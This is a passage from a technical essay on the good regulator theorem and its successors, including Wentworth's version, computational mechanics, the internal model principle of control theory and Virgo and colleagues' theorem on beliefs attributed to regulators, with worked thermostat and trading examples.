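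Rich tasks guarantee that M contains the relevant information, but the minimal memory condition is needed to exclude everything else. Without it, the trader could keep a photograph of the sky. The photograph would still determine the posterior, because the half of the proof that relies on rich tasks doesn't depend on how much M holds. But it would also contain the shapes of the clouds and a passing aeroplane. Few people would call it a model of tomorrow's rain, and someone would still have to work out the chance of rain from it in the morning.

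The condition also requires the regulator to secure the best possible results first and only then economise on memory. Brains and computers presumably trade performance against memory. If each bit of memory cost the trader more than 0.025 a day, she would be better off overall with two notes.

A memory that is too small for the whole posterior does not always hold a blurred version of it. *Natural Abstraction* (2023), an essay on when agents with different goals would want to remember the same things, gives an example. The surroundings have two unrelated features, one with four possible values and the other with five. Acting on the four-valued feature fails one time in a hundred, while acting on the five-valued feature always works. An agent with room for four memory values does best to record the four-valued feature, but with room for five, it does best to record only the five-valued one.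 The two memories have no information in common, so a small memory is not necessarily a less detailed version of a larger one.

If the insurer named the price before the trader looked at the sky, she could decide on the spot and would not need a note. If there were only ever one price, she could just write "buy" or "don't" on the note and follow it in the morning without thinking about rain. *Some Remarks* similarly says that an agent with one fixed goal needs only a model of the utility it can expect. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a program can find a good policy by learning a value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each state, and the model of the environment "does not seem so important". Wentworth's result is compatible with this, because his regulator learns its goal only in the second round.

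*Rich tasks.* M can leave out something that affects the outcome. Suppose frost costs the trader 0.3 in spoiled vegetables whatever she does. She may be able to predict frost well from the evening sky, but it never changes whether she should buy the insurance. If S includes frost as well as rain, the tasks are not rich, and a minimal M leaves out frost. The theorem therefore gives a model of a whole system only if every possible difference in belief about the system would change some decision.

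*A unique optimum.* Wentworth says that his conclusion still holds without this assumption because minimality can replace it, but he does not work out the details. The definition of richness then needs some care. Suppose the only price is 0.6. On a hazy evening, buying and declining are equally good. The sets of best responses are {decline} for a clear sky, {buy, decline} for a hazy one and {buy} for the others, so they differ for all three posteriors. Yet two notes are enough, because the trader can treat hazy skies like cloudy ones. When ties are possible, the proof requires that, for any two posteriors, some task has no response that is best for both.

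### Whether M alone contains the posterior

Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior". *Natural Abstraction* disputes this, starting from an older theory about the value of information.

Economists and statisticians use the Blackwell order to compare sources of information. It ranks one signal at least as high as another if every decision-maker could do at least as well with it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this is equivalent to being able to produce the lower-ranked signal from the higher-ranked one by adding randomness. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked. For example, suppose one trader's notes separate clear skies from the rest, and another's separate clear or hazy skies from the rest. At a price of 0.5, the first trader's expected cost is 0.425 and the second's is 0.45. At 0.75, the costs are 0.6125 and 0.575.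 Neither set of notes is better for every task, even though the second holds more information (1 bit against 0.81).

*Natural Abstraction* adapts this order to tasks whose outcomes depend on S and not directly on X. Wentworth's question then becomes which is the smallest memory that ranks at least as high as every other. As in his answer, that memory groups the observations by their posteriors. For the trader, it is the three notes, and a complete record of the sky would be no better for any task that depends only on the rain.

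But a grouping of observations does not specify the probabilities they imply. In a climate where the chances of rain after the same four skies were 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the trader would write the same three notes on the same evenings. Someone who found her notebook and knew which sky had led to which note still could not tell which climate she lived in. *Natural Abstraction* concludes that M alone does not contain all the information in the posterior. M and the strategy together do, because a regulator that responds optimally to every possible task must have responses suited to what each value of M implies about S. The designer can build in that knowledge beforehand, so it need not pass through M.

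If the insurer quotes every price from 0 to 1, the trader's decisions reveal the posterior. With the note for a hazy sky, she buys at any price below 0.6 and declines at any price above it, so the price at which she stops buying is the posterior. If the insurer quotes only 0.5 and 0.75, her decisions show only whether the chance of rain is below 0.5, above 0.75 or in between, and they would be the same in both climates. Wentworth's richness condition is therefore enough to make M separate the posteriors, but too weak for anyone to read off their values, even someone who knows the strategy.

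She could instead write three plans, "never buy", "buy only at 0.5" and "buy at either price", and these notes would have exactly the same entropy as "20%", "60%" and "90%". The proof gives no reason to prefer the notes with probabilities, since it matches M to the posterior by matching both to the strategy. The objection that the mapping in the 1970 theorem is really a policy therefore still has some force. Unlike in that theorem, M has to work for tasks the regulator has not yet received, and as the number of possible tasks grows, a list of plans becomes a very clumsy substitute for a single probability. However, the theorem counts bits of information, and the list and the probability are equal by that measure.

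### The same object in computational mechanics

Physicists reached nearly the same construction by asking what one must remember to predict a process. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) assigns two histories of a process to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the representation built from these states, which they call an ε-machine, is the smallest one consistent with accurate prediction.

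In one simple random process, which produces an endless string of 0s and 1s, the symbol after a 1 is always 0, and the symbol after a 0 is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the last symbol matters for predicting the future, so the process has two causal states. The last symbol is 0 two-thirds of the time and 1 one-third of the time, which gives the states an entropy of 0.92 bits. This is the statistical complexity of the process, the amount of information that an ideal predictor has to store.

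If X is the past of a process and S is its future, then M in Wentworth's theorem is the causal state of computational mechanics. Computational mechanics assumes that the goal is to predict everything predictable, whereas Wentworth assumes only that the regulator's goal is to do well at its tasks, and shows when the two goals are equivalent.

Storing a posterior can take far more bits than the information it gives about the outcome. In the string of 0s and 1s, the predictor has to store 0.92 bits, although past and future share only 0.25 bits of information. The trader's three notes hold 1.5 bits, but their mutual information with the rain is 0.28 bits. Even a perfect summary of weak evidence leaves most of the uncertainty in place, and it still has to record which piece of evidence turned up.

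*Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's commentary for an anthology of classics in complexity science, reinterprets Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper using this theory and later work on information and nonlinear dynamics. It presents current research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s.

Crutchfield had already worked on a physical counterpart to Ashby's law of requisite variety with Boyd and Mandal. Their paper *Leveraging Environmental Correlations* (2016) concerns information engines, which read a sequence of symbols and use its regularities to extract energy from their surroundings. In a sequence without memory, the only regularity is that some symbols are more common than others. Where earlier symbols affect later ones, the engine needs a memory of its own, and their principle is that an efficient engine's memory should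 reflect the memory of its input. They also infer that if biologists find memory in an assembly of molecules in a cell, the assembly has adapted to an environment with structure in time. This inference holds only as far as the molecules are efficient, so it has the same weakness as Wentworth's optimality condition. But unlike Wentworth's argument, theirs doesn't require a second observation that selects the task, because the engine needs memory to extract energy efficiently.

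### Applying the theorem to a trained neural network

Readers of Wentworth's post immediately applied his set-up to neural networks because it closely resembles machine learning. On the obvious reading, X is the training data, M is the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), Y is a new input and R is the network's answer. S is whatever in the world determines which answers are right. A network that labels photographs no longer has its training data when a new photograph arrives, so whatever it needs from that data has to be in the weights. Wentworth told one reader that assigning these roles would take care and would differ between network designs, but that he expected it to be possible for most designs in use.

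Assigning the roles is easier than showing that the theorem's conditions hold. Training reduces a network's errors on its examples, but doesn't guarantee the best possible answer to every new input given the evidence in the data. Ordinary training also doesn't push the weights to hold as little information as they can. Large networks memorise passages and images from their training data exactly or nearly exactly, which makes their weights more like the trader's photograph than her notes. Richness is plausible for a network that has to answer many kinds of questions, but checking it would require the posterior over S given the whole training set, which nobody can write down.

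Half of the theorem would still hold if minimality failed. If a network answered a rich enough range of inputs optimally, its weights would determine the posterior, whatever else they contained. The objection from *Natural Abstraction* is also weaker here, because the weights fix the network's responses as well as its memory, so anyone who has the weights and the network's design has both M and the strategy. One reader suggested a weaker claim that might hold during training, that the network would come to store whatever has affected its performance so far, and more of it as the tasks became more varied. This is a reasonable conjecture, but neither Wentworth's proof nor the 1970 one covers learning.

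The theorem might also apply to what a network retains while it runs. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries an internal state of fixed size from each word to the next. If X is the earlier words, M the state and Y the later words, then M is a bottleneck between X and Y. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate internal record for every earlier word it can access, so it has much less need to compress them.

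Even if all the conditions held, a researcher would still have to find M. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth illustrates the difficulty with the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar although its measurements are very noisy. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they detect sugar and lose them at a steady rate. If the concentration stays constant, the number of phosphates drifts back to a baseline, so a high number means that the sugar is increasing and a low number means that it is decreasing. The bacterium keeps swimming when the number is high, and tumbles and sets off in a random direction when it is low. The phosphates are a memory of recent concentrations, and because the bacterium always does the same job, it may need only a record of the trend.

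Wentworth says biologists describe this as an internal model that guides decisions, but their equations contain only chemical quantities that change over time, none of them labelled as a belief or a goal. He knows of no general method for working out an organism's world model from such equations, and he thinks neural networks pose the same problem. Biologists have at least identified the molecules that store memory in *E. coli*, whereas a researcher studying a network with billions of weights would first have to find the numbers that do this.

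## Feedback controllers and the internal model principle

In the theorems so far, the regulator learns about the disturbance before choosing its response. Most controllers people build, including thermostats, react only after an error has occurred. Conant and Ashby called this error-controlled regulation and described it as "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because it cannot reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero. But control engineers have known since the 1930s how to make such a regulator settle at zero error. This requires an added component that looks much more like a model than the mapping in the 1970 theorem does.

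### Ashby's argument against error control

Ashby's conclusion that a regulator can never be perfect if its success cuts off its own information also has a short proof. Suppose, as in the law of requisite variety, that any fixed response gives a different outcome for each disturbance, and that the regulator's response depends only on the outcome. If two disturbances led to the same outcome, the regulator would respond to both in the same way. But the same response to different disturbances gives different outcomes, a contradiction. There must therefore be as many outcomes as disturbances, so the regulator has not reduced the variety of outcomes.

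Ashby still considered thermostats useful. Real outcomes usually lie on a scale, so a regulator can respond to a small error in time to prevent a large one. The body, for example, makes more red blood cells after its tissues have been short of oxygen, whether the cause is heart disease or a move to the mountains.

Conant and Ashby thought their theorem also covered error control, as long as information about the disturbance reaches the regulator through S. However, their proof assumes the designer can choose any table p(R|S). The designer of a thermostat doesn't have that freedom, because a thermostat responds to Z, and Z depends on the thermostat's own earlier actions.

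### Watt's governor and the thermostat

James Watt's governor keeps the flywheel of a steam engine turning at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which carries two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends. When the spindle speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the spindle slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a machine can regulate well without representing anything, and that cognition might work the same way. He contrasted the governor with an imaginary computerised one that would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate the necessary change in steam pressure and adjust the valve.

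Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed of the engine, though many people are tempted to say it does. Explanations of the governor never mention representations, so he thought the word added nothing. He also held that correlation is not enough for representation, and that even the correlation is poor because the angle lags behind whenever the speed changes. His deepest reason was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle for the concept of representation.

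In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), Bechtel replies to each point. An explanation can rely on one thing standing in for another without using the word "representation". The speed of a flywheel cannot move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into a form the valve linkage could use. Bechtel agrees that correlation is not enough and adds that a representation needs a user, here the valve. An arm angle that lags behind the speed misrepresents it slightly, as any representation may. One thing can stand in for another while also affecting it.

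Bechtel's reply seems right as far as it goes, but it does not show that the governor contains a model. The angle stands in for the engine's speed, which is the outcome, Z. No part of the governor stands in for the load on the engine or the pressure in the boiler, which are what disturb the speed, and no part predicts what the engine will do next. (Virgo and colleagues would still let an observer attribute beliefs to some feedback controllers.)

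The governor does not regulate perfectly, though. The valve opening depends only on the angle of the arms, and once the engine has settled, the angle depends only on the speed. A heavier load requires more steam, which the engine gets only if the arms hang lower, so it has to run a little slower. An on-off thermostat is imperfect too, since it lets the room warm and cool within a band. Both devices show that good regulation is possible without much of a model, but they don't show that perfect regulation is.

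The reader who asked Harwood for a practical example of the 1970 theorem thought that it doesn't apply to any of control theory, even to controllers that contain models. The theorem leaves out time, and real systems always have influences that nobody has modelled. Harwood agreed that the theorem is of little use for most practical control, but was studying it to understand agents, not to build better thermostats. The reader replied that using the available means to reach a goal is practically the definition of a control system, so a theory of agents has to cover thermostats too. This is a strong objection, and there is no good answer to it in the 1970 theorem. For systems that change continuously over time, Harwood recommended a different result, the internal model principle.

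### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Suppose an air-conditioner has to hold a room at a set temperature while the sun warms it. Let e be the error in degrees, d the heating from the sun, and R the output of the air-conditioner, which is negative when it cools. With time in hours, suppose the room obeys

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -e + R + d$$

The term −e is there because a room that is too warm loses heat through its walls. If the sun shines steadily with d = 1 and the air-conditioner is off, the room settles 1 degree too warm.

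The simplest feedback is proportional control, in which the machine's output is proportional to the error. If R = −4e, the equation becomes de/dt = −5e + 1, and the room settles where de/dt is zero, at e = 0.2. The error cannot disappear, because with no error the machine would produce no cooling and the sun would warm the room again. A stronger response, such as R = −99e, reduces the error to 0.01 degrees but does not remove it. In a real machine, very strong responses also amplify sensor noise and can make the temperature oscillate.

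Integral control adds a quantity q that accumulates the error over time:

$$R = -4e - q, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 4e$$

While the room is too warm, q grows and the cooling increases. The room can settle only when q stops changing, which requires e = 0. At that point q = 1, which exactly cancels the heat from the sun. If the sun comes out when the room is at the right temperature and q = 0, the error rises to 0.16 degrees within half an hour and falls to 0.002 degrees after five hours.

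Ashby's proof does not rule this out, because it assumes that the response depends only on the present outcome. The integrator makes the response depend on past outcomes as well. Once the error has gone, the regulator receives no more information about the sun, just as Ashby said, but it has already stored the number it needs. Some variation still remains over a whole day, as Conant and Ashby said, because the error returns briefly whenever the sunshine changes.

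The integrator works because q can stay at any constant value without an error to sustain it, and the disturbance is also constant. If the sunshine grows steadily instead, with d = t, then q has to keep growing too, which takes a permanent error of 0.25 degrees. If the sunshine rises and falls as sin t, the integrator is always behind. To remove that error, the controller needs an oscillator:

$$R = -4e - p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = v + 4e, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -p$$

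When e = 0, p oscillates by itself at the same frequency as the disturbance. The designer has to build in the frequency, but feedback adjusts the size and timing of the oscillation until it cancels the sun's effect. The following table gives the largest error, in degrees, that remains once each controller has settled.

| Controller | d = 1 | d = sin t | d = sin 2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
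| With integrator | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| With oscillator | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Each addition removes one kind of disturbance completely and makes little difference to the others. With either addition, the controller does slightly worse against sin 2t than proportional control alone.

### What the principle requires

In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975), the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved that the match between controller and disturbance is necessary for a broad class of linear systems. They returned to the result in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976). In these systems, a regulator that keeps working when the system's parameters change slightly must have feedback from the quantity it regulates. It must also contain, within the feedback loop, a model of the dynamics of the disturbances it cancels and of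 any moving target it follows. If it regulates several quantities, it needs a copy of the model for each.

The condition about small changes is essential because an air-conditioner that produced R = −1 all day would also cancel steady sunshine, without feedback or an integrator. But if the cooling unit delivered 10% less than its rating, the room would end up 0.1 degrees too warm. With an integrator, q would rise to about 1.11 and the error would still go to zero.

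The controller copies only the dynamics of the disturbance. The integrator stays constant like steady sunshine, and the oscillator swings like periodic sunshine. Neither contains anything about the walls. If the room lost heat twice as fast, the term −e would become −2e and the same integrator would still remove the error. The controller also has no information about why the sunshine varies, or about any feature of the weather that does not affect the room.

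Within those limits, this is a more substantial model than the mapping in the 1970 theorem. The controller stores the value of q where an engineer could read it, and changing the stored value would change the temperature of the room. The copy also stays synchronized with the original, which the 1970 theorem doesn't guarantee.

### The abstract version

*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) extended the result from linear equations to abstract automata, machines that step from one state to the next by a fixed rule. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives a version that uses only sets and functions, and Kai Cai and Wonham treat it at greater length in a textbook.

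The earlier three-state example can illustrate this. The outcome is again Z = (S + R) mod 3, but S now cycles through 0, 1 and 2, and the regulator receives only Z. It keeps a counter, c, and outputs R = −c. After each step it replaces c with (c + 1 + Z) mod 3. If S is 2 while c is 0, then Z is 2, and the next value of c is (0 + 1 + 2) mod 3 = 0. The next value of S is also 0, so the error, Z, falls to 0 and stays there, and the counter goes through the same cycle as S.

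To state the general result, let j be the joint state of the controller and everything around it, here the pair (S, c). Let α(j) be the joint state one step later, γ(j) the controller's part of j, and K the set of joint states in which there is no error. The theorem has four conditions:

- Stability: from any starting point, the joint system ends up in a final set of states that it never leaves, where the state of the outside world determines everything else.
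- Perfect regulation: the whole of this final set lies in K.
- Feedback: while there is no error, the controller's next state depends only on its present one.
- Observability, which Wonham also calls detectability: two different states in the final set sooner or later lead to different controller states.

The feedback condition holds for a controller whose only input is the error, since within K that input is always zero. In symbols, for any j and j′ in K,

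$$\gamma(j) = \gamma(j') \;\Rightarrow\; \gamma(\alpha(j)) = \gamma(\alpha(j'))$$

It follows that the controller has its own rule for stepping from state to state while regulation is perfect. If two different states in the final set had the same controller state, then by the feedback condition their next controller states would also be the same, and so would all the later ones. Observability rules this out. Each state of the outside world therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's steps match those of the outside world.

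Observability determines how much of the outside world the controller has to copy. If a lamp switched between red and green without affecting the controller, the observability condition would fail. Wonham says that one can then replace the outside world with the part the controller can observe.

In Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem, S is random and the regulator has direct access to it. In the abstract internal model principle, the regulator receives only the error, and it succeeds because the disturbance follows a fixed rule. If S took a new random value at every step, the counter would be wrong two times in three, and no regulator that received only Z could do better.

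An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet the conditions. It never holds the room at one temperature, so its regulation is not perfect. If every temperature in its band counted as good, the feedback condition would fail instead, because the switch responds to the temperature within that band. Wonham suggests that versions of the principle may exist for on-off controllers but does not prove one.

### Do the conditions assume the conclusion?

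Harwood also wrote an explanation of the abstract principle. One reader objected that the theorem sounded extremely trivial because it seemed to assume its conclusion, and Harwood replied that this was about right. The feedback condition makes the controller run by itself, and observability makes its behaviour reveal the state of the outside world, so little remains to prove.

Another critic pointed out that the two conditions together imply that different states in the final set have different controller states. The theorem then amounts to observing that one can rename every state of a system and run the same dynamics on the new names. By that standard, a list of new names would contain a model of the system. The critic suggested treating the principle as a definition of "internal model" rather than a theorem about internal models.

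Harwood's defence was that the conditions are supposed to hold naturally in real controllers that work, so the theorem is relevant to actual machines. Wonham also has a second version, which replaces the feedback condition with a requirement that regulation remain perfect under many changes of parameters. These changes must be rich enough to put the outside world and the regulated system into any of their states. The controller's next state can then depend only on its present one, since otherwise some change would disrupt regulation. The richness of the changes plays a similar role to the richness of the tasks in Wentworth's theorem.

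The complaint is fair when applied to the simpler abstract version, but much less so when applied to the linear result. Francis and Wonham start from an engineering goal, keeping the error at zero despite small faults, and show which component the controller must have. Someone who had never heard of an integrator could learn from their result that a controller needs one to cancel a constant disturbance such as steady sunshine.

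However, real controllers meet the conditions only approximately. The error usually approaches zero without reaching it, and noise keeps disturbing it, so the controller never runs entirely by itself. Harwood considered treating small errors as zero, but doubted that this would work for every system, because the neglected errors might grow in a chaotic one.

Another problem is that two machines can match without being connected. Harwood's example is a pair of accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. They go through the same states, so each counts as a model of the other, but hitting one with a hammer has no effect on the other. The stability condition in Wonham's 2018 version would exclude this pair, because clocks that start out of step stay out of step. But the argument that the controller copies the outside world doesn't use that condition, so it applies equally to clocks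 that happen to agree. Thobani has a related example in which a rock on a beach counts as a model of the waves. In the three-state example, the connection comes from adding Z to the counter. This correction happens only when there is an error, so the theorem doesn't cover it, because it describes the controller only when there is no error.

Harwood therefore wanted a stronger theorem in which changes in the world cause changes in the model, the controller's actions appear explicitly, and the world can be partly random. It should cover bad states as well as good ones, since anything that steers the world from bad to good has to deal with both.

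One later proposal addresses part of this by including the controller's plan, meaning the state it will enter next from each joint state. Someone who knows the plan for every joint state can rule out any account of the world's dynamics that would put the controller in a state other than the planned one. Suppose a controller moves a cart along a track towards position 0, and its internal state records the direction of travel. The plan alone is consistent with several next positions for the cart, but sometimes only one remains if we also know that the cart never leaves a certain stretch of track. The plan also covers bad states, so it can carry information about the world before regulation has succeeded. But the proposal is again closer to a definition than a theorem, and it does not yet require the controller to achieve anything.

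## Beliefs that an observer can attribute to a regulator

Harwood wanted a theorem in which changes in the world cause changes in the model and the regulator's actions appear explicitly. A 2025 theorem by Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci has both features. They presented it at a conference on artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated creatures and simple robots. Many of these work without an apparent internal model, so they look like counterexamples to the claim in Conant and Ashby's title. Virgo and colleagues defend that claim by redefining "model". In their sense, a regulator has a model if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change in a reasonable way as it receives information. By this definition, every good regulator has a model, including the ones that Conant and Ashby set aside as needlessly complex.

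### Two machines in a loop

Virgo and colleagues call the regulator the agent, and describe the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other. Time goes in steps, and nothing is random. The agent has an internal state, c, which determines its output, R. The output and the system state, S, together determine the next system state and a sensor reading, X. The agent then moves to a new internal state, which depends on its old one and the reading. With small letters for particular values and a dash for the next step,

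$$r = f(c), \qquad (s', x) = g(s, r), \qquad c' = k(c, x)$$

A small thermostat fits this scheme. The room's temperature is a whole number from 0 to 5. At each step it rises by 1 if the heater is on and falls by 1 if the heater is off, but it never goes above 5 or below 0. The sensor then reads "low" if the new temperature is 2 or below and "high" if it is 3 or above. The thermostat switches the heater on after a low reading and off after a high one. Its internal state, which is also its output, is either "on" or "off". For example, if the heater is on at 2 degrees, the room warms to 3, the sensor reads high and the heater goes off.

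The goal is a good set, G, as in Conant and Ashby's first definition of regulation, but here G contains pairs (c, s) of an internal state and a system state. For a thermostat, G would allow any internal state as long as the temperature is acceptable. For a lizard that has to keep its body warm, G would allow any surroundings as long as the lizard's internal state is acceptable.

Whether an agent stays within G usually depends on where it and its environment start. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a *regulating set*, V, as a set of pairs with three properties:

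- V contains at least one pair.
- V is closed under the dynamics, so any pair in V leads to another pair in V at the next step.
- V lies inside G.

If the agent and its environment start in V, they stay in V, and therefore in G, forever. The agent is a good regulator for G if at least one such set exists.

Suppose the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 2 or 3 degrees. G then contains four pairs. If the heater is on at 3, the room warms to 4, and if it is off at 2, the room cools to 1, so neither pair can belong to V. The other two lead to each other, which makes {(on, 2), (off, 3)} the only regulating set.

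### From a regulating set to beliefs

Imagine a person who does not know the system state, but knows that it is somewhere in a set B. She produces the output r and receives the reading x. The states that are still possible are

$$\text{after}(B, r, x) = \{\, s' : g(s, r) = (s', x) \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}$$

This is similar to Bayesian updating but simpler, because she tracks only what is possible and not how probable it is. Virgo and colleagues also let her forget, by adopting any larger set that contains this one.

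A *belief map* assigns a set B(c) to each internal state of the agent, meaning the system states that the agent considers possible when it is in c. The map is consistent if the agent's beliefs always change as the person's could:

$$\text{after}(B(c), f(c), x) \subseteq B(k(c, x)) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } x$$

For each agent state c, a *normative map* assigns a second set, N(c), of the system states that would satisfy the agent's goal. Virgo and colleagues call the agent a subjective good regulator if its belief map is consistent, B(c) lies inside N(c) for every c, and B(c) is non-empty for at least one c. From its own point of view, such an agent is meeting its goal and will continue to. An empty B(c) would be a contradictory belief, since no system state fits it. An agent that starts with a non-empty B(c) can reach a state with an empty one only if it receives a reading that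 its beliefs had ruled out.

According to the theorem, an agent is a good regulator exactly when it is a subjective good regulator with these two maps:

$$B(c) = \{\, s : (c, s) \in V \,\}, \qquad N(c) = \{\, s : (c, s) \in G \,\}$$

To find out what the agent believes in a given internal state, one collects all the system states that V pairs with it.

The proof matches the parts of the two definitions. V contains a pair if and only if some B(c) is non-empty, and V lies inside G if and only if every B(c) lies inside N(c). It remains to show that V is closed if and only if B is consistent. If a pair (c, s) in V leads to the system state s′ with the reading x, the agent moves to k(c, x), so the new pair is in V exactly when s′ belongs to B(k(c, x)). For fixed c and x, the states s′ reached with reading x from states s in B(c) form the set after(B(c), f(c), x). V is therefore closed exactly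 when this set lies inside B(k(c, x)) for every c and x, which is the definition of consistency for B.

Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that the two maps are the regulating set and the good set "in disguise". An engineer who already knows V will learn nothing from B about how the thermostat behaves. As with the abstract internal model principle, the result's interest depends on whether the definitions are good. But it is not obvious in advance that staying inside a set is equivalent to updating beliefs consistently.

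### What the thermostat believes

If the goal is 2 to 3 degrees, "on" means it is 2 degrees and "off" means it is 3 degrees. A thermostat that believes it is 2 degrees and has its heater on should expect 3 degrees and a high reading, and both occur.

If we relax the goal to a range of 1 to 4 degrees, there are nine regulating sets, all of which include the two pairs from before. The table below gives some possible readings of the thermostat's states.

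| Goal | Regulating set | "On" means | "Off" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | the only one | 2 | 3 |
| 1 to 4 | the smallest | 2 | 3 |
| 1 to 4 | one of medium size | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| 1 to 4 | the largest | 1, 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 0 to 5 | the largest | anything | anything |

The largest set for 1 to 4 degrees includes (on, 3) and (off, 2). The thermostat can start in either of these, but it never gets into them by itself, because it only switches on after a reading of 2 or below. The medium-sized set leaves them out and is probably closest to what an engineer would say the two states mean.

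The largest set also shows why Virgo and colleagues need forgetting. Suppose the heater is on and the temperature could be 1, 2 or 3. After one step it could be 2, 3 or 4, and a careful reasoner would conclude from a low reading that it is 2. But the thermostat is still in the state "on", which can't store this more precise conclusion, so its belief is still "1, 2 or 3".

If the observer always takes the largest set, the same machine has different beliefs under different goals. A wider goal makes the beliefs vaguer. When the goal is 0 to 5 degrees, failure is impossible and the beliefs exclude nothing. Virgo and colleagues do not require the largest set, partly because a smaller one may be much easier to identify. Even with a fixed goal, a smaller set gives the thermostat sharper beliefs, but they are only sure to be true if the room and the heater start inside that set. For example, if "on"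 means exactly 2 degrees and someone switches the heater on at 1 degree, the thermostat's belief is false.

The beliefs also need not be about the room the thermostat is in. The proof requires only that the agent *would* regulate an environment with the rule g if it were coupled to one. An observer can therefore interpret a thermostat in a box on a shop shelf in all the same ways.

### Doorstops and detectives

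A doorstop is the authors' example of a regulator without an interesting model. It has one internal state, one output and one possible sensor reading. If the good set contains the situations in which the door is open, and the doorstop keeps the door open, then it is a good regulator and, by the theorem, an observer can attribute a belief to it. The belief is always that the situation is in V, although V itself might be very complicated because it has to cover every combination of draughts and passers-by that the doorstop can withstand.

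At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects until only the culprit remains. The beliefs that the theorem lets an observer attribute to the detective should change with every clue and reflect what the detective knows. Most artificial-life creatures presumably fall between these extremes.

Virgo and colleagues conclude that the apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem are regulators with trivial or nearly trivial models. The regulator of the lamp in the cellar was a similar case. Virgo and colleagues accept such models and drop the practical advice that Conant and Ashby drew from the theorem. A doorstop has a model in this sense though nobody designed one, so the theorem gives an engineer no reason to start by building a model.

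A test for triviality would make this answer more satisfying. Virgo and colleagues suggest that a model is less trivial the more its owner is "intertwined" with the environment, with each affecting the other in complex ways, but they don't define this idea. One could test whether B(c) varies with c, though the result depends on the observer's choices. With a goal of 0 to 5 degrees, the thermostat fails this test if V is the largest set and passes if V is smaller. A regulator can also pass for irrelevant reasons. Suppose a clock is glued to the doorstop, and V contains only the situations in which the door is open and the clock is right. At noon, the observer can then attribute to the doorstop the belief that it is noon, although this belief has nothing to do with the door.

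### The debt to Dennett

The idea that beliefs depend partly on an observer comes from Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what something will do by treating it as rational, with beliefs and goals. According to *Dennett's Ark*, a review in the London Review of Books, Dennett thinks we take this stance because it works, and he sometimes extends it to a machine as simple as a thermostat. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) admitted that attributing beliefs to animals, infants, computers or robots invites argument.

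Virgo and colleagues apply the stance to the good set. Anyone can measure the physical dynamics of a thermostat and its room, but no measurement shows what *should* happen. An observer supplies that, perhaps as the machine's designer or as a biologist with a hypothesis about what an organism evolved to do. She also decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and which regulating set to use.

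The observer still can't attribute just any beliefs. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict all human movements from physics alone, without thinking of people as having beliefs. In the passage that *The intentional stance* reproduces, he says that they would still miss something "perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. The theorem's counterpart to these patterns is whether V is closed, which is a matter of fact once the observer has chosen V. No consistent belief map about this room can make "on" mean exactly 4 degrees, because a heater that is on at 4 degrees will be on at 2 degrees a few steps later.

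*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" for when the intentional stance is worth taking. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many stimuli. No single chemical explanation covers all of this behaviour, but saying that the animal wants food unifies it. A thermostat closes one switch through one mechanism, so on this approach it is hard to see what attributing beliefs to it would add.

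Attempts to make the stance mathematical have run into this problem too. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider a system's behaviour without its internal states, and ask for which combinations of environment and goal that behaviour would be the best possible. (The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).) Every system has at least one such combination, including systems that are not agents. For any deterministic behaviour, the observer can say that the system believes it will have no chance of success if it ever does anything else. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would often be a useful explanation, but their framework cannot rank it below a better one. They suspect that the solution lies in the limits on what real agents can compute and remember.

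An agent's goal can also affect the beliefs that an observer attributes to it. Suppose an agent only needs to succeed once and cannot tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it succeeded at the first step, in which case it would need action A to succeed again. Otherwise it needs action B. The agent should choose B, since a second success is worth nothing. An observer who knows only the agent's actions could therefore conclude that the agent is sure it failed at the first step.

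### Bayesian beliefs and the internal model principle

The belief map developed from a probabilistic version, the *interpretation map*, which Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) introduced in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. An interpretation map assigns to each internal state of a machine a probability distribution over hidden features of the world. When the machine receives an input and changes state, the new state's distribution must match the result of updating the old state's distribution by Bayes' theorem.

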